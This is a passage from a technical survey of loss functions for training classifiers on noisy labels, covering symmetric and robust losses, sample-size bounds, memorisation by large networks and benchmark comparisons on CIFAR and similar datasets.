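Ghosh and colleagues' 2017 proof that mean absolute error is classification-calibrated gives a different minimiser, u = p. The proof replaces the expected loss with Σ|p_k − u_k|, the distance between the output and the class probabilities. But the expected loss is the average distance between the output and the individual labels, which is not the same as the distance to the average label. The same substitution is harmless for squared error because it changes the expected loss only by a constant. Their conclusion about mean absolute error still holds, because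 (1, 0, 0) and p predict the same class.

Probabilities matter to anyone who acts on a classifier's confidence, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a person. A classifier is reliable, or calibrated, if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the photographs it gives a 70% probability of "cat" should show cats. Olmin and Lindsten showed that noise changes the minimiser of every strictly proper loss, so no loss that keeps its minimiser under noise can be strictly proper. They also proved that symmetric losses fail a weaker requirement that concerns only calibration.

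A model trained with cross-entropy on noisy labels doesn't give reliable probabilities either. At a uniform flip rate of 0.3, the cross-entropy minimiser is underconfident, assigning 0.645 to a class whose clean probability is 0.90, while the minimiser of mean absolute error is overconfident, assigning it 1. However, a user who knows the flip rate can correct the cross-entropy output, since (0.645 − 0.15)/0.55 = 0.90. The mean absolute error output can't be corrected, because it is 1 whether the clean probability is 0.90 or 0.40.

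### Slow training

Suppose a network gives the labelled class a probability of u_y = 0.01. The derivative of the loss with respect to u_y is −1/u_y = −100 for cross-entropy and always −2 for mean absolute error. Training adjusts the probabilities through the raw scores, so the derivative with respect to the labelled class's raw score, z_y, is more informative. Its size is 1 − u_y for cross-entropy and 2u_y(1 − u_y) for mean absolute error.

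| u_y | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Unhinged (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

At u_y = 0.01, the gradient of cross-entropy is 50 times that of mean absolute error. In general, the gradient of mean absolute error is 2u_y times that of cross-entropy, so training with mean absolute error amounts to training with cross-entropy with each example weighted by 2u_y. Once the network classifies a mislabelled photograph correctly, the wrong label has a small u_y and little influence. But a correctly labelled photograph that the network has not yet learned also has a small u_y, so it has little influence too.

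With 100 classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 0.01, so every example starts with a small weight. A higher learning rate would compensate for this only until the network has learned some of the examples, because their weights are then far larger than those of the others.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues report that on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, training with mean absolute error gives 16.7% accuracy and training with cross-entropy gives 77.3%. The number of classes does not fully explain this gap, because Ghosh and colleagues found mean absolute error slightly more accurate than cross-entropy (80.8% against 78.4%) on cleanly labelled news articles in 46 classes.

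Symmetry alone does not make training slow. The gradient of the unhinged loss, which is symmetric, never shrinks, and the same CIFAR-100 network trained with it reaches 74.7% accuracy on clean labels. Because this loss has no lower bound, Lemire Paquin and colleagues had to divide each vector of scores by its length to avoid numerical overflow.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Generalised cross-entropy is

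L(f(x), y) = (1 − u_y^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

At q = 1 this loss is mean absolute error in its 1 − u_y form, and as q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. Its gradient is u_y^q times that of cross-entropy. When u_y = 0.01, this factor is about 0.04 for q = 0.7 and 0.01 for mean absolute error. With q = 0.7, an example fitted this badly therefore has about four times as much influence as under mean absolute error, but only about a twenty-fifth as much as under cross-entropy.

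Generalised cross-entropy is not symmetric when q < 1, so its guarantee is only approximate. For ten classes and q = 0.7, the sum of the loss over all labels varies by up to 1.42. The bound for nearly symmetric losses then limits the clean risk of the noisy minimiser to at most 0.11 above the lowest possible value at a uniform flip rate of 0.4. At a flip rate of 0.8 the bound is 1.14, which is of little use because the loss never exceeds 1.43.

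But with an unrestricted model class, equal accuracy holds exactly under uniform noise at rates below (K − 1)/K. Minimising the expected loss at one input gives outputs proportional to p_k^(1/(1 − q)), which keeps the classes in the same order but exaggerates the differences between them. The table shows the minimiser's probability for "cat" for a photograph with clean probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

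| Loss | Clean labels | Flip rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.900 | 0.645 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.9997 | 0.973 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |

Sypherd and colleagues study this family under the name α-loss, with q = 1 − 1/α, and recommend α > 1 for simple models. At α = 3 (q = 2/3), the noisy risk on Long and Servedio's 2010 points is lowest at weights of about (42, 0), which classify all the points correctly. The flipped copies of the point (1, 0) then have a margin of about −42, but the loss on each is at most 1.5, compared with about 42 under log loss.

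Wang and colleagues object that such mixtures keep an undesirable property of cross-entropy, because the derivative with respect to u_y still grows without limit as u_y approaches zero. They are right, but the derivative with respect to the raw score shrinks to zero. In practice, a wrong label has more influence than under mean absolute error and can still mislead the network late in training.

### Asymmetric and variation-bounded losses

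An asymmetric loss satisfies a weaker condition than symmetry. Suppose the K labels have weights w_1, …, w_K, and one label t has the largest weight. The loss is asymmetric for these weights if the output u that minimises Σ w_k L(u, k) puts all its mass on t. Now suppose each input's correct label is certain, and w_k is the probability that its noisy label is k. The clean and noisy minimisers are then the same wherever the correct label is the most probable noisy label.

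This covers uniform, class-conditional and input-dependent noise. But the argument treats each input separately, so it only works if the model class is flexible enough to give every input its own best output. The symmetry theorem for uniform noise doesn't require this flexibility.

Wang and colleagues (2025) give a simple test for losses ℓ(u_y) that depend only on the probability of the labelled class. Moving a little probability from class i to class t reduces the loss for label t at a rate of w_t|ℓ'(u_t)| and increases the loss for label i at a rate of w_i|ℓ'(u_i)|. The move never raises the total if |ℓ'(u_i)|/|ℓ'(u_t)| is at most w_t/w_i. This condition always holds if the variation ratio, the steepest slope of ℓ divided by its shallowest, is at most w_t/w_i for every wrong label i.

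| Noise | Largest permitted variation ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 classes, uniform, 40% | 13.5 |
| 10 classes, uniform, 80% | 2.25 |
| 100 classes, uniform, 80% | 24.75 |
| Any number of classes, 40% flipped to one wrong class | 1.5 |

Mean absolute error has a ratio of 1 and always qualifies, while cross-entropy has an infinite ratio. Wang and colleagues modify cross-entropy to −log(u_y + a), which they call variation cross-entropy. Its ratio is (1 + a)/a, so a user can choose a to suit the expected noise. Another of their losses, a^(−u_y) with a > 1, has a ratio of a.

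How much this helps with slow training depends on the permitted ratio. Under mean absolute error, the gradient at u_y = 0.01 is a twenty-fifth of the gradient at u_y = 0.5. Variation cross-entropy raises this fraction to about two fifths if the ratio is 24.75, but only to about a twentieth if it is 1.5. Wang and colleagues say their losses can be fully robust and efficient at the same time, which is plausible for uniform noise over many classes but much less so when most errors confuse one particular class with another.

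### Symmetrised losses

Lemire Paquin and colleagues (2026) keep exact symmetry and deal with slow training differently. One of their losses, α-MAE, mixes the unhinged loss with mean absolute error:

(1 − α) × (average score − z_y) + αK(1 − u_y).

The parameter α is unrelated to the α-loss. Both parts of the mixture are symmetric, so the mixture is too, and the theorem for uniform noise applies for any α and any model class. For α below 1, the unhinged part supplies a gradient on examples with a small u_y, where mean absolute error has almost none. The other loss, SGCE, is generalised cross-entropy minus its average over the labels. It moves from the unhinged loss to mean absolute error as q rises from 0 to 1.

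They also consider differentiable symmetric losses that treat the classes alike and never increase as the labelled class's score rises. They show that near any output with equal scores, every such loss is approximately a multiple of the unhinged loss, unless its gradient there is zero. Cross-entropy has the same linear approximation, so it behaves almost like a symmetric loss while the scores are still close together.

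### Losses built from functions of one variable

Hu and Ma (2026) construct losses from a decreasing function h of a single probability. Their first construction, target separation, gives the loss h(u_y) − a Σ_{k≠y} h(u_k). With a = 1/(K − 1), this loss is symmetric and equals K/(K − 1) times the symmetrised loss of Lemire Paquin and colleagues.

With a smaller a, the loss is no longer exactly symmetric, but the subtraction still makes the asymmetry condition easier to meet than it would be with h(u_y) alone. When the noisy labels have probabilities w_k, the expected loss is the sum of [w_k − a(1 − w_k)]h(u_k), so the subtraction lowers the weight on class k from w_k to w_k − a(1 − w_k). With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, setting a = 1/30 lowers the correct label's weight from 0.200 to 0.173 and each wrong label's from 0.089 to 0.059. The ratio of the two weights rises from 2.25 to 2.96,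 so the condition allows the slope of h to vary more.

The second construction, binary reduction, compares the labelled class with each other class k by applying a two-class loss to the probabilities u_y/(u_y + u_k) and u_k/(u_y + u_k), then averages the results over k. If the two-class loss is symmetric, so is the average. Hu and Ma suggest that a network fitting wrong labels often raises the probabilities of several unrelated classes at once, and that pairwise comparisons discourage this. Their losses BEF and BQF combine both constructions, with the slope of the underlying function given by an exponential formula in BEF and a quadratic one in BQF.

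In their tests on the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, balanced combinations of the two constructions did better than either alone. This supports using both, although it doesn't show that the explanation about unrelated classes is correct.

### Benchmark results

The three groups report results on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of network. The table shows their accuracy in per cent alongside each group's own cross-entropy result. Wang and colleagues add normalised cross-entropy to their loss.

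| Group and loss | Clean | Uniform 40% | Uniform 80% | Class-conditional 40% | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, cross-entropy | 71.0 | 38.0 | 8.0 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, variation cross-entropy | 72.5 | 64.8 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 57.4 |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues, cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 | 45.5 | – |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues, α-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
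| Hu and Ma, cross-entropy | 71.4 | 40.0 | 7.8 | 41.8 | 49.7 |
| Hu and Ma, BQF | 71.5 | 64.6 | 29.8 | 60.3 | 59.8 |

Under uniform noise the three new losses perform almost equally well, even though only α-MAE is exactly symmetric. All three perform much better than cross-entropy, but the margin depends on how well each group tuned its baseline. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss, which probably explains why their cross-entropy results are higher.

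BQF appears to have a large advantage under class-conditional noise, but the training schedule can matter just as much. Lemire Paquin and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually in their main experiments. When they instead held it constant for the first 95% of training and then divided it by ten, the accuracy of α-MAE at 40% class-conditional noise rose from 42.0% to 65.0%, while cross-entropy gained less than four points. The other two groups do not report results with this schedule, so the column does not show which loss is best for such noise.

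Gains over cross-entropy on naturally noisy data vary. On WebVision, a set of photographs from web searches, Wang and colleagues report 69.7% accuracy for variation cross-entropy, Hu and Ma 72.2% for BEF, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues 74.0% for SGCE. Their cross-entropy baselines range from 61.2% to 65.5%. On Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes in 14 categories, variation cross-entropy and BEF both reach about 70%, only two points more than cross-entropy.

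### Noisy preferences between answers

Developers of language models also train on noisy binary labels. A person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a careless choice amounts to a flipped label. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common training method, applies log loss to these comparisons. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a modified loss and reports that it withstands noisy preferences better than ordinary DPO.

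*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) replaces log loss with symmetric losses and proves that training with them improves the model's policy, the rule it uses to choose answers. It also notes that an earlier method, Robust Preference Optimization, used a symmetric loss based on the sigmoid.

The theorem for two classes applies directly to preference comparisons if every comparison has the same flip rate. That assumption is doubtful, because people probably make more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality. As in other two-class problems, the minimiser of the sigmoid loss over an unrestricted model class shows which answer people tend to prefer but not by how much, so it is the same for a 55% majority as for a 95% one.

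## How many more examples noise demands

Under uniform noise, a symmetric loss ranks classifiers by risk in the same order as without noise, but the differences between their risks are multiplied by g = 1 − ηK/(K − 1), which shrinks them. Because a training set gives only estimates of the risks, smaller differences take more examples to detect.

### Does the theorem cover the training set itself?

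Manwani and Sastry end their proof for the 0-1 loss by remarking that it also applies to empirical risk. The distribution of the inputs is then the empirical one, which gives each of the n training inputs a probability of 1/n. In their 2014 paper with Ghosh, they write more carefully that the theorem in this case concerns the noisy empirical risk averaged over the label noise. They call this a "plausibility argument" and leave a formal proof to later work.

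The second reading is correct. The proof uses the expected loss at each input, which averages over both labels the input might have received. Fixing the inputs does not remove this average. A real dataset contains only one draw of the noise, so each input has either the right label or the wrong one.

Suppose the training set is ten photographs of cats and dogs, and each label is wrong with probability η = 0.3. Classifier A gets all ten photographs right, while B gets only the last one wrong. Averaged over the noise, A has an error rate of 0.30 and B one of 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, so A is the minimiser. But in a single noisy dataset, A and B make the same predictions on the first nine photographs, so which has the lower empirical risk depends only on the tenth label. With probability 0.3 that label is wrong, and B has the lower empirical risk.

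### Repeated labels

Collecting m independent labels for each input is one way to bring the risk on the training set closer to the averaged risk. The table gives the probability that most of an input's labels are wrong in a two-class task.

| Labels per input | η = 0.3 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 101 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 |

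Manwani and Sastry's remark describes the limit of infinitely many labels per input. Getting down to 2% takes about 25 labels at a flip rate of 0.3 and about 100 at 0.4. The correct label's expected lead is m(1 − 2η), while the random variation in that lead grows only as √m. The required m is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², and halving 1 − 2η from 0.4 to 0.2 quadruples it. (Real labellers are not independent. If most people mistake a particular cat for a dog, asking more of them does not help.)

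Most datasets have one label per input, but a limited model class can pool the labels of different inputs. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs are strings of d bits and the classifier may use only the number of ones. Sorting the training examples into d + 1 groups by their number of ones and predicting the majority label in each group minimises the 0-1 loss on the training set. The labels of 0110 and 1010 are then treated as two labels for the same input, because both strings contain two ones.

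### A bound for finite samples

Let Δ be the largest gap between the empirical and the population noisy risk of any classifier in the model class. Let f̂ be the minimiser of the empirical noisy risk. Its population noisy risk is at most Δ above its empirical one, which is no higher than the empirical noisy risk of the clean minimiser f*, which in turn is at most Δ above the population noisy risk of f*. Hence

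R_η(f̂) − R_η(f*) ≤ 2Δ.

For a symmetric loss, the left side equals g times the difference in clean risk, so

R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ 2Δ/g.

It remains to bound Δ. If the model class contains N classifiers and the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives Δ ≤ √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The excess clean risk is then at most ε if

n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ)/(ε²g²).

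For two classes and the 0-1 loss, this is the sample size that Angluin and Laird published in 1988. Diochnos gives a full proof. In the example with bit strings, there are 2,048 classifiers when d = 10. For an excess error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula gives about 2,300 examples with clean labels, 14,100 at a flip rate of 0.3 and 56,600 at 0.4.

For an infinite model class, ln N in the formula is usually replaced by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. This adds some logarithmic factors. The loss must also be bounded. A non-negative symmetric loss is always bounded, because none of its values can exceed C, but the unhinged loss is bounded only if the scores are limited.

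For a fixed model class and a fixed target, noise multiplies the required sample by 1/g²:

| Flip rate | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | – | 9 | 6.4 |
| 0.8 | – | 81 | 27 |

The columns differ because the table counts flipped labels. If we instead count the fraction p of labels redrawn at random, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p)² for any number of classes. With 80% of labels flipped, the bound gives the same guarantee for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs as for about 620 photographs with clean labels.

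Training with a symmetric loss doesn't require knowing η, but deciding how many examples to collect does. Diochnos describes a procedure, also due to Angluin and Laird, that finds an upper limit on η for two classes. It tries the values 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops once some classifier's error rate on the sample is far enough below the current value. This works if the model class contains a perfect classifier, because that classifier's noisy error rate is η. With high probability, the resulting limit is valid, and its distance from one half is at least a quarter of η's distance from one half. Planning with this limit instead of η therefore makes the sample at most 16 times larger.

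### From low loss to few mistakes

In 2017, Ghosh and colleagues proved a finite-sample theorem for uniform noise, a symmetric loss and a model class of finite VC dimension. They showed that the error rate of the classifier trained on noisy labels converges to that of the clean population minimiser, at a speed that does not depend on the data distribution. In their proof, the excess clean error is at most e/g, where e is the standard VC bound on the excess noisy error.

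The proof works for the 0-1 loss but has a gap for any other loss, because the VC bound applies to the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training set, whereas training returns the one with the lowest average loss.

The problem arises even with two classifiers, two classes and clean labels, when the loss is mean absolute error in its 1 − u_y form. Classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 0.61 on every input, so it makes no mistakes and has a risk of 0.39. Classifier B gives the correct label a probability of 1 on 60% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its risk is 0.40 and its error rate is 40%. A minimises the population risk, but in a sample of 1,000 examples B has the lower average loss about a quarter of the time. Choosing B adds 40 percentage points of error, whereas the corresponding bound for two classifiers would put the excess error below 10 points with 95% probability.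 If A's probability were 0.6001 instead of 0.61, telling the two apart would take around a hundred million examples, so no rate of convergence holds for every distribution.

Repairing the proof takes two steps. The first is to bound Δ for the loss that training minimises. Natarajan and colleagues do this using the product of the loss's steepest slope and the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how well its classifiers can match random labels. For linear classifiers with bounded weights and inputs, the bound shrinks as 1/√n, whatever the number of input features.

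The second step is to get from excess loss to excess error. For the loss 1 − u_y this is short. Suppose the most probable class at some input has probability p_max, and the classifier predicts class j, with probability p_j. Its excess error there is p_max − p_j. Since j is the predicted class, u_j is at least 1/K, so the excess expected loss is at least (p_max − p_j)/K. Averaging over the inputs and adding the earlier bound gives

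excess error ≤ K(A + 2Δ/g),

where the excess is over the best possible classifier, and A is the amount by which the lowest clean risk in the model class exceeds the lowest clean risk of any classifier at all.

In the example with two classifiers, A is 0.39 and the bound is useless. A richer model class makes A smaller but Δ larger. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure for their corrected losses, where 1/(1 − η₊ − η₋) replaces 1/g. Their factor has a different origin, because the correction keeps differences in risk the same size as on clean data but makes the loss steeper, which increases Δ.

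### How much of the cost is unavoidable

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) shows that part of the factor 1/g² is unavoidable, whatever the loss or algorithm. It starts from Le Cam's method, a standard way to prove that no algorithm can have an excess risk below some f(n) after n clean examples. Under uniform noise, the paper's theorem raises this limit to f(gn), the same limit as for gn clean examples.

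This is because uniform noise amounts to redrawing a fraction 1 − g of the labels at random. A learner who knew which labels had been redrawn could discard them and keep about gn correct ones, and a learner without that information cannot do better. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, the informed learner would have about 5,600 correctly labelled photographs, compared with the 620 in the upper bound.

Van Rooyen and Williamson could not say in general whether the upper or the lower bound is responsible for such gaps. For two classes, the repeated-label calculation shows that the number of examples needed does grow as 1/(1 − 2η)² at high noise rates, whatever the loss. Suppose only two classifiers are possible, one of them is perfect, and they differ on a region with 10% of the inputs. Only labels from that region help to choose between them, and no method does better than following the majority of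 those labels. Keeping the chance of a wrong choice to 2% then takes about 250 examples at a flip rate of 0.3 and 1,000 at 0.4.

This matters when deciding which labels to buy, the decision van Rooyen and Williamson want to inform. By the square law, one label with a 10% chance of being wrong is worth about 16 labels with a 40% chance. By their lower bound alone, it would be worth only 4.

The table of growth factors is probably too pessimistic when there are many classes. Suppose that K = 10, the noise rate is 80%, and we have to choose between the correct class and one particular wrong class. About 71% of the labels name neither class and can be ignored. Of the rest, 69% are correct, as in a two-class task with a flip rate of 0.31. Around 90 labels, including the ignored ones, are then enough for a 2% chance of error. The two-class task at 40% noise needs slightly more, although its growth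 factor in the table is only 25, compared with 81 for the ten-class task.

The formula for n also overestimates the number of examples needed when ε is small. If the two classifiers differ on only 1% of the inputs, about 2,500 examples at a flip rate of 0.3 are enough to reduce the chance of choosing the wrong one to 2%, but the formula gives 660,000. The formula assumes the two risks are estimated separately, even though the two classifiers have identical losses on 99% of the data. Diochnos credits Laird with a bound that grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² for model classes that contain a perfect classifier, and Simon with a similar lower bound based on the VC dimension.

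This faster rate assumes that the flip rate stays below one half by a fixed margin for every input. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, consider two-class noise that may come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that few inputs are that noisy. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, is larger when there are fewer such inputs. They prove that the best achievable sample size grows as 1/ε^(2−α), where ε is the excess error measured on the noisy labels. Halving ε takes between two and four times as many examples. Their algorithm reaches this rate by separating regions with different noise levels. Plain minimisation of the 0-1 loss, which ignores the noise, is known to need at most a logarithmic factor more examples.

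### When ignoring the noise is close to optimal

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes and for noise that depends on the input. They measure the damage at each input by its relative signal strength. For each class other than the most probable one, they divide the gap between its probability and the highest probability in the noisy labels by the same gap in the clean labels. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios. If noise turns the probabilities (0.05, 0.70, 0.25) into (0.10, 0.60, 0.30), the ratios are 0.50/0.65 and 0.30/0.45, so the strength is 0.67. The strength is zero if the noise changes the most probable class. Under uniform noise, it equals g wherever the clean probabilities have a single highest value.

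Suppose the strength is above κ on all but a share s of the inputs. Zhu and colleagues compare the worst-case excess error of any method with that of minimising the 0-1 loss as if the labels were clean:

| | Error that more data cannot remove | Error that shrinks with n |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, at least | s(K − 1)/K | proportional to 1/(κ√n) |
| Ignoring the noise, at most | s | about √V/(κ√n), up to logarithmic factors |

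V is a multiclass version of the VC dimension. The second row applies only if the model class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. As noise weakens the signal, the sample size again grows as an inverse square, here 1/κ².

Earlier results covered parts of this. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives conditions under which the clean excess error of any classifier is at most a fixed multiple of its noisy excess error. The bound applies when the noise leaves the best classifier unchanged, which corresponds to s = 0. For two classes, *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that the worst-case excess error is at least proportional to the noise level, and that ignoring the noise attains the best dependence on that level.

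In these results, "optimal" refers to the worst case for a learner who knows only limits on the noise's severity. Knowing more about the noise can completely change what is achievable. In the earlier example with flip rates of 30% for cats and 10% for dogs, the photographs that the noise pushes into the wrong class have a signal strength of zero. More data cannot correct these errors, but knowing the two rates can.

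If the noise rates are unknown, estimating them takes additional examples. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) gives a lower bound with two parts, one for the classification problem and one for estimating the noise probabilities. The second part can dominate when the clean class probabilities approach their extremes only gradually, presumably because few inputs then have a nearly certain class from which to estimate the flip rate. Noise then slows the rate of learning instead of just multiplying the required sample size by a constant.

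Zhu and colleagues also tried ignoring the noise in practice. They took image features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, and fitted only a linear classifier to the human-labelled versions of CIFAR. It reached 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100N, while the best of the four specialised methods they compared reached 73.8%. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where 40.2% of the labels are wrong, it reached 95.7%, slightly below the best specialised method at 96.3%. They estimate that s is at most 4% there, which would explain why the wrong labels do little harm.

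The features, which come from a network trained on other images, explain much of this result. The linear classifier also minimised cross-entropy rather than the 0-1 loss used in the theory. Still, these bounds are informative for limited model classes such as linear classifiers on fixed features. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained every layer of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased.

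## Networks that can memorise wrong labels

The finite-sample bounds are useful only for model classes that cannot fit every possible labelling of the training data. Large neural networks usually can. Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Zhang and others in which standard image networks easily fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For such a network, minimising the empirical risk means reproducing every wrong label, even when the loss is mean absolute error.

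### A thousand photographs with 400 wrong labels

Suppose the n training inputs are all different and the model class can fit any labelling of them. Let u_i be the probability that the classifier assigns to the training label of input i, whether that label is right or wrong. The empirical risk under mean absolute error is

(1/n) Σ (2 − 2u_i).

No term is negative, and a term is zero only if u_i = 1. The empirical risk is therefore zero exactly when the classifier gives every training label, including every wrong one, a probability of 1. Softmax outputs never reach 1, so a real network can only bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. A classifier that gives each correct class a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 on the correct labels and 2 on the wrong ones. Its empirical risk is twice the share of wrong labels, or about 2η.

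With 1,000 photographs and η = 0.4, about 400 labels are wrong and the correct classifier has an empirical risk of about 0.8. Each wrong label it reproduced would lower this risk by 0.002. We call a classifier that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, a memoriser, and its empirical risk is zero. The table compares the two classifiers on these photographs for K = 10 classes.

| Mean absolute error against | Correct classifier | Memoriser |
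|---|---|---|
| The training labels | 0.80 | 0 |
| New labels with fresh noise at the same rate | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| The correct labels | 0 | 0.80 |

The population theorem still holds. For ten classes at this flip rate, every classifier has a noisy population risk of 0.8 + 0.556 R_D(f), where R_D(f) is its clean risk, so this risk cannot be below 0.8. The memoriser's empirical risk of zero therefore underestimates its noisy population risk by at least 0.8. With a gap of 0.8, the finite-sample bound 2Δ/g on excess clean risk is 2.88, which is greater than the loss's maximum value.

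The empirical risk also does not determine how a memoriser classifies new photographs. Two memorisers might both reproduce the 1,000 labels, and so have an empirical risk of zero, while one classifies every other photograph correctly and the other classifies them all wrongly.

Like mean absolute error, squared error and cross-entropy are zero only when the classifier fits every training label with certainty, so all three losses have the same minimisers on these data. If training always found a minimiser, replacing cross-entropy with mean absolute error could help only by changing which memorising classifier training found.

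Convergence theorems for neural networks avoid the problem by letting the number of examples grow beyond what the network can memorise. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) prove that the empirical minimisers of a family of robust losses approach the set of population minimisers, even though many settings of the weights compute the same function. Their theorem keeps the weights in a fixed, bounded set while the number of examples grows without limit, so it doesn't describe a network that can still fit every training label.

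### The 2017 experiments

Mean absolute error became popular for noisy labels largely because of experiments with networks. In 2017, Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several text datasets, flipping labels only in the training sets. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test data, first after training without noise and then after training with a uniform flip rate of 60%. RCV1 and Newswire contain news articles, and Newsgroups contains messages from online discussion groups.

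| Dataset | Training examples | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 99.4 → 58.9 | 99.2 → 97.7 | 99.2 → 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 78.1 → 30.8 | 80.7 → 52.6 | 78.1 → 53.3 |
| RCV1 | 213,000 | 91.3 → 79.1 | 90.1 → 86.8 | 87.3 → 86.4 |
| Newswire | 8,982 | 78.4 → 46.7 | 79.2 → 40.8 | 80.8 → 63.6 |
| Newsgroups | 11,314 | 80.1 → 64.4 | 80.0 → 63.5 | 78.9 → 73.2 |

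Mean absolute error lost the least accuracy on all five datasets. Ghosh and colleagues took this as support for their theorem, but the theorem doesn't predict the gap between the losses. With a flexible enough network, unlimited data and ten classes, cross-entropy is also as accurate under 60% uniform noise as it is with clean labels. The 39-point gap on MNIST must therefore come from the finite sample, the training procedure, or a network too inflexible to represent the noisy class probabilities. The last is unlikely, because even small networks can fit wrong labels on MNIST.

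The results for squared error also fit the theorem poorly. Squared error is not symmetric, yet it did almost as well as mean absolute error on both image datasets and slightly better on RCV1. It did slightly worse than cross-entropy on the two smallest datasets.

The theorem is most likely to apply to the Newsgroups model, which has no hidden layer and only 5,000 input features, so it cannot fit every possible labelling of 11,314 messages. The model lost 5.7 points with mean absolute error and 15.7 with cross-entropy, as one would expect if the theorem applied.

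All but one of the networks used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so makes individual labels harder to memorise. Ghosh and colleagues observed that more dropout made cross-entropy less sensitive to noise. Mean absolute error gave almost the same accuracy on MNIST without dropout, so its advantage did not depend on dropout.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues recently reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 77.3% for mean absolute error and 51.9% for cross-entropy at the same 60% flip rate. The gap between the losses is similar to the 2017 gap, but both accuracies are more than 20 points higher. Changing the network and training setup therefore affected accuracy about as much as changing the loss did.

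### Starting from memorised labels

Olmin and Lindsten tested whether mean absolute error keeps a network from memorising wrong labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST, with labels flipped uniformly at rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 and a constant learning rate. Within 500 epochs, or passes through the training data, the networks trained with cross-entropy fitted nearly all of their training labels at every flip rate, and their accuracy on clean test data declined. Networks trained with mean absolute error from random weights settled at a high test accuracy, much as in the 2017 experiments.

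They then trained a third group with mean absolute error, but started each network from the weights that cross-entropy had reached after 500 epochs. These networks remained overfitted, although training should have moved them away from the memorised labels if the loss itself favoured the correct classifier on these data. At every flip rate, they also reached a lower training loss than the networks that had started from random weights.

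The memorising networks' lower training loss is the more important result, because it means that the networks with high test accuracy had not minimised the training loss. Olmin and Lindsten conclude that those networks must have been stuck in local minima, whereas the theorem concerns global minima.

The shape of the loss suggests why the starting point matters so much. The gradient of mean absolute error, 2u_y(1 − u_y), is tiny when u_y is close to 0 or 1. It is about 0.0002 whether the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.0001 or has already memorised the label and gives it 0.9999, so training on that example hardly changes the probability in either case. A network that starts near either extreme may therefore stay there for a long time.

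However, a network with a very small gradient is not necessarily at a local minimum, and it may still drift towards memorisation if training continues for long enough.

### Losses as weights on examples

Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, explain robustness by how much each example influences training at each stage. They begin with the margin of an example, which compares the raw score z_y of the labelled class with the scores of all the others:

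Δ = z_y − log Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k).

For the photograph with scores 3.8 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 0 for horse, the margin Δ is 2.18 if the label is "cat" and −3.89 if it is "horse". The probability of the labelled class, u_y = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), depends only on the margin. The gradient of any loss that depends only on u_y is therefore the gradient of the margin times a number that acts as a weight on the example. The gradients of these losses differ only in that weight.

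The weight is 1 − u_y for cross-entropy, u_y^q(1 − u_y) for generalised cross-entropy, and u_y(1 − u_y) for mean absolute error written as 1 − u_y. The table gives the weights for two photographs of cats that both produce the output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02).

| Loss | Label "cat" (correct) | Label "horse" (wrong) | Ratio of correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.980 | 0.10 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 1.5 |
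| Mean absolute error | 0.090 | 0.020 | 4.6 |

Under cross-entropy, the mislabelled photograph has about ten times as much influence as the correctly labelled one, but under mean absolute error it has less than a quarter as much.

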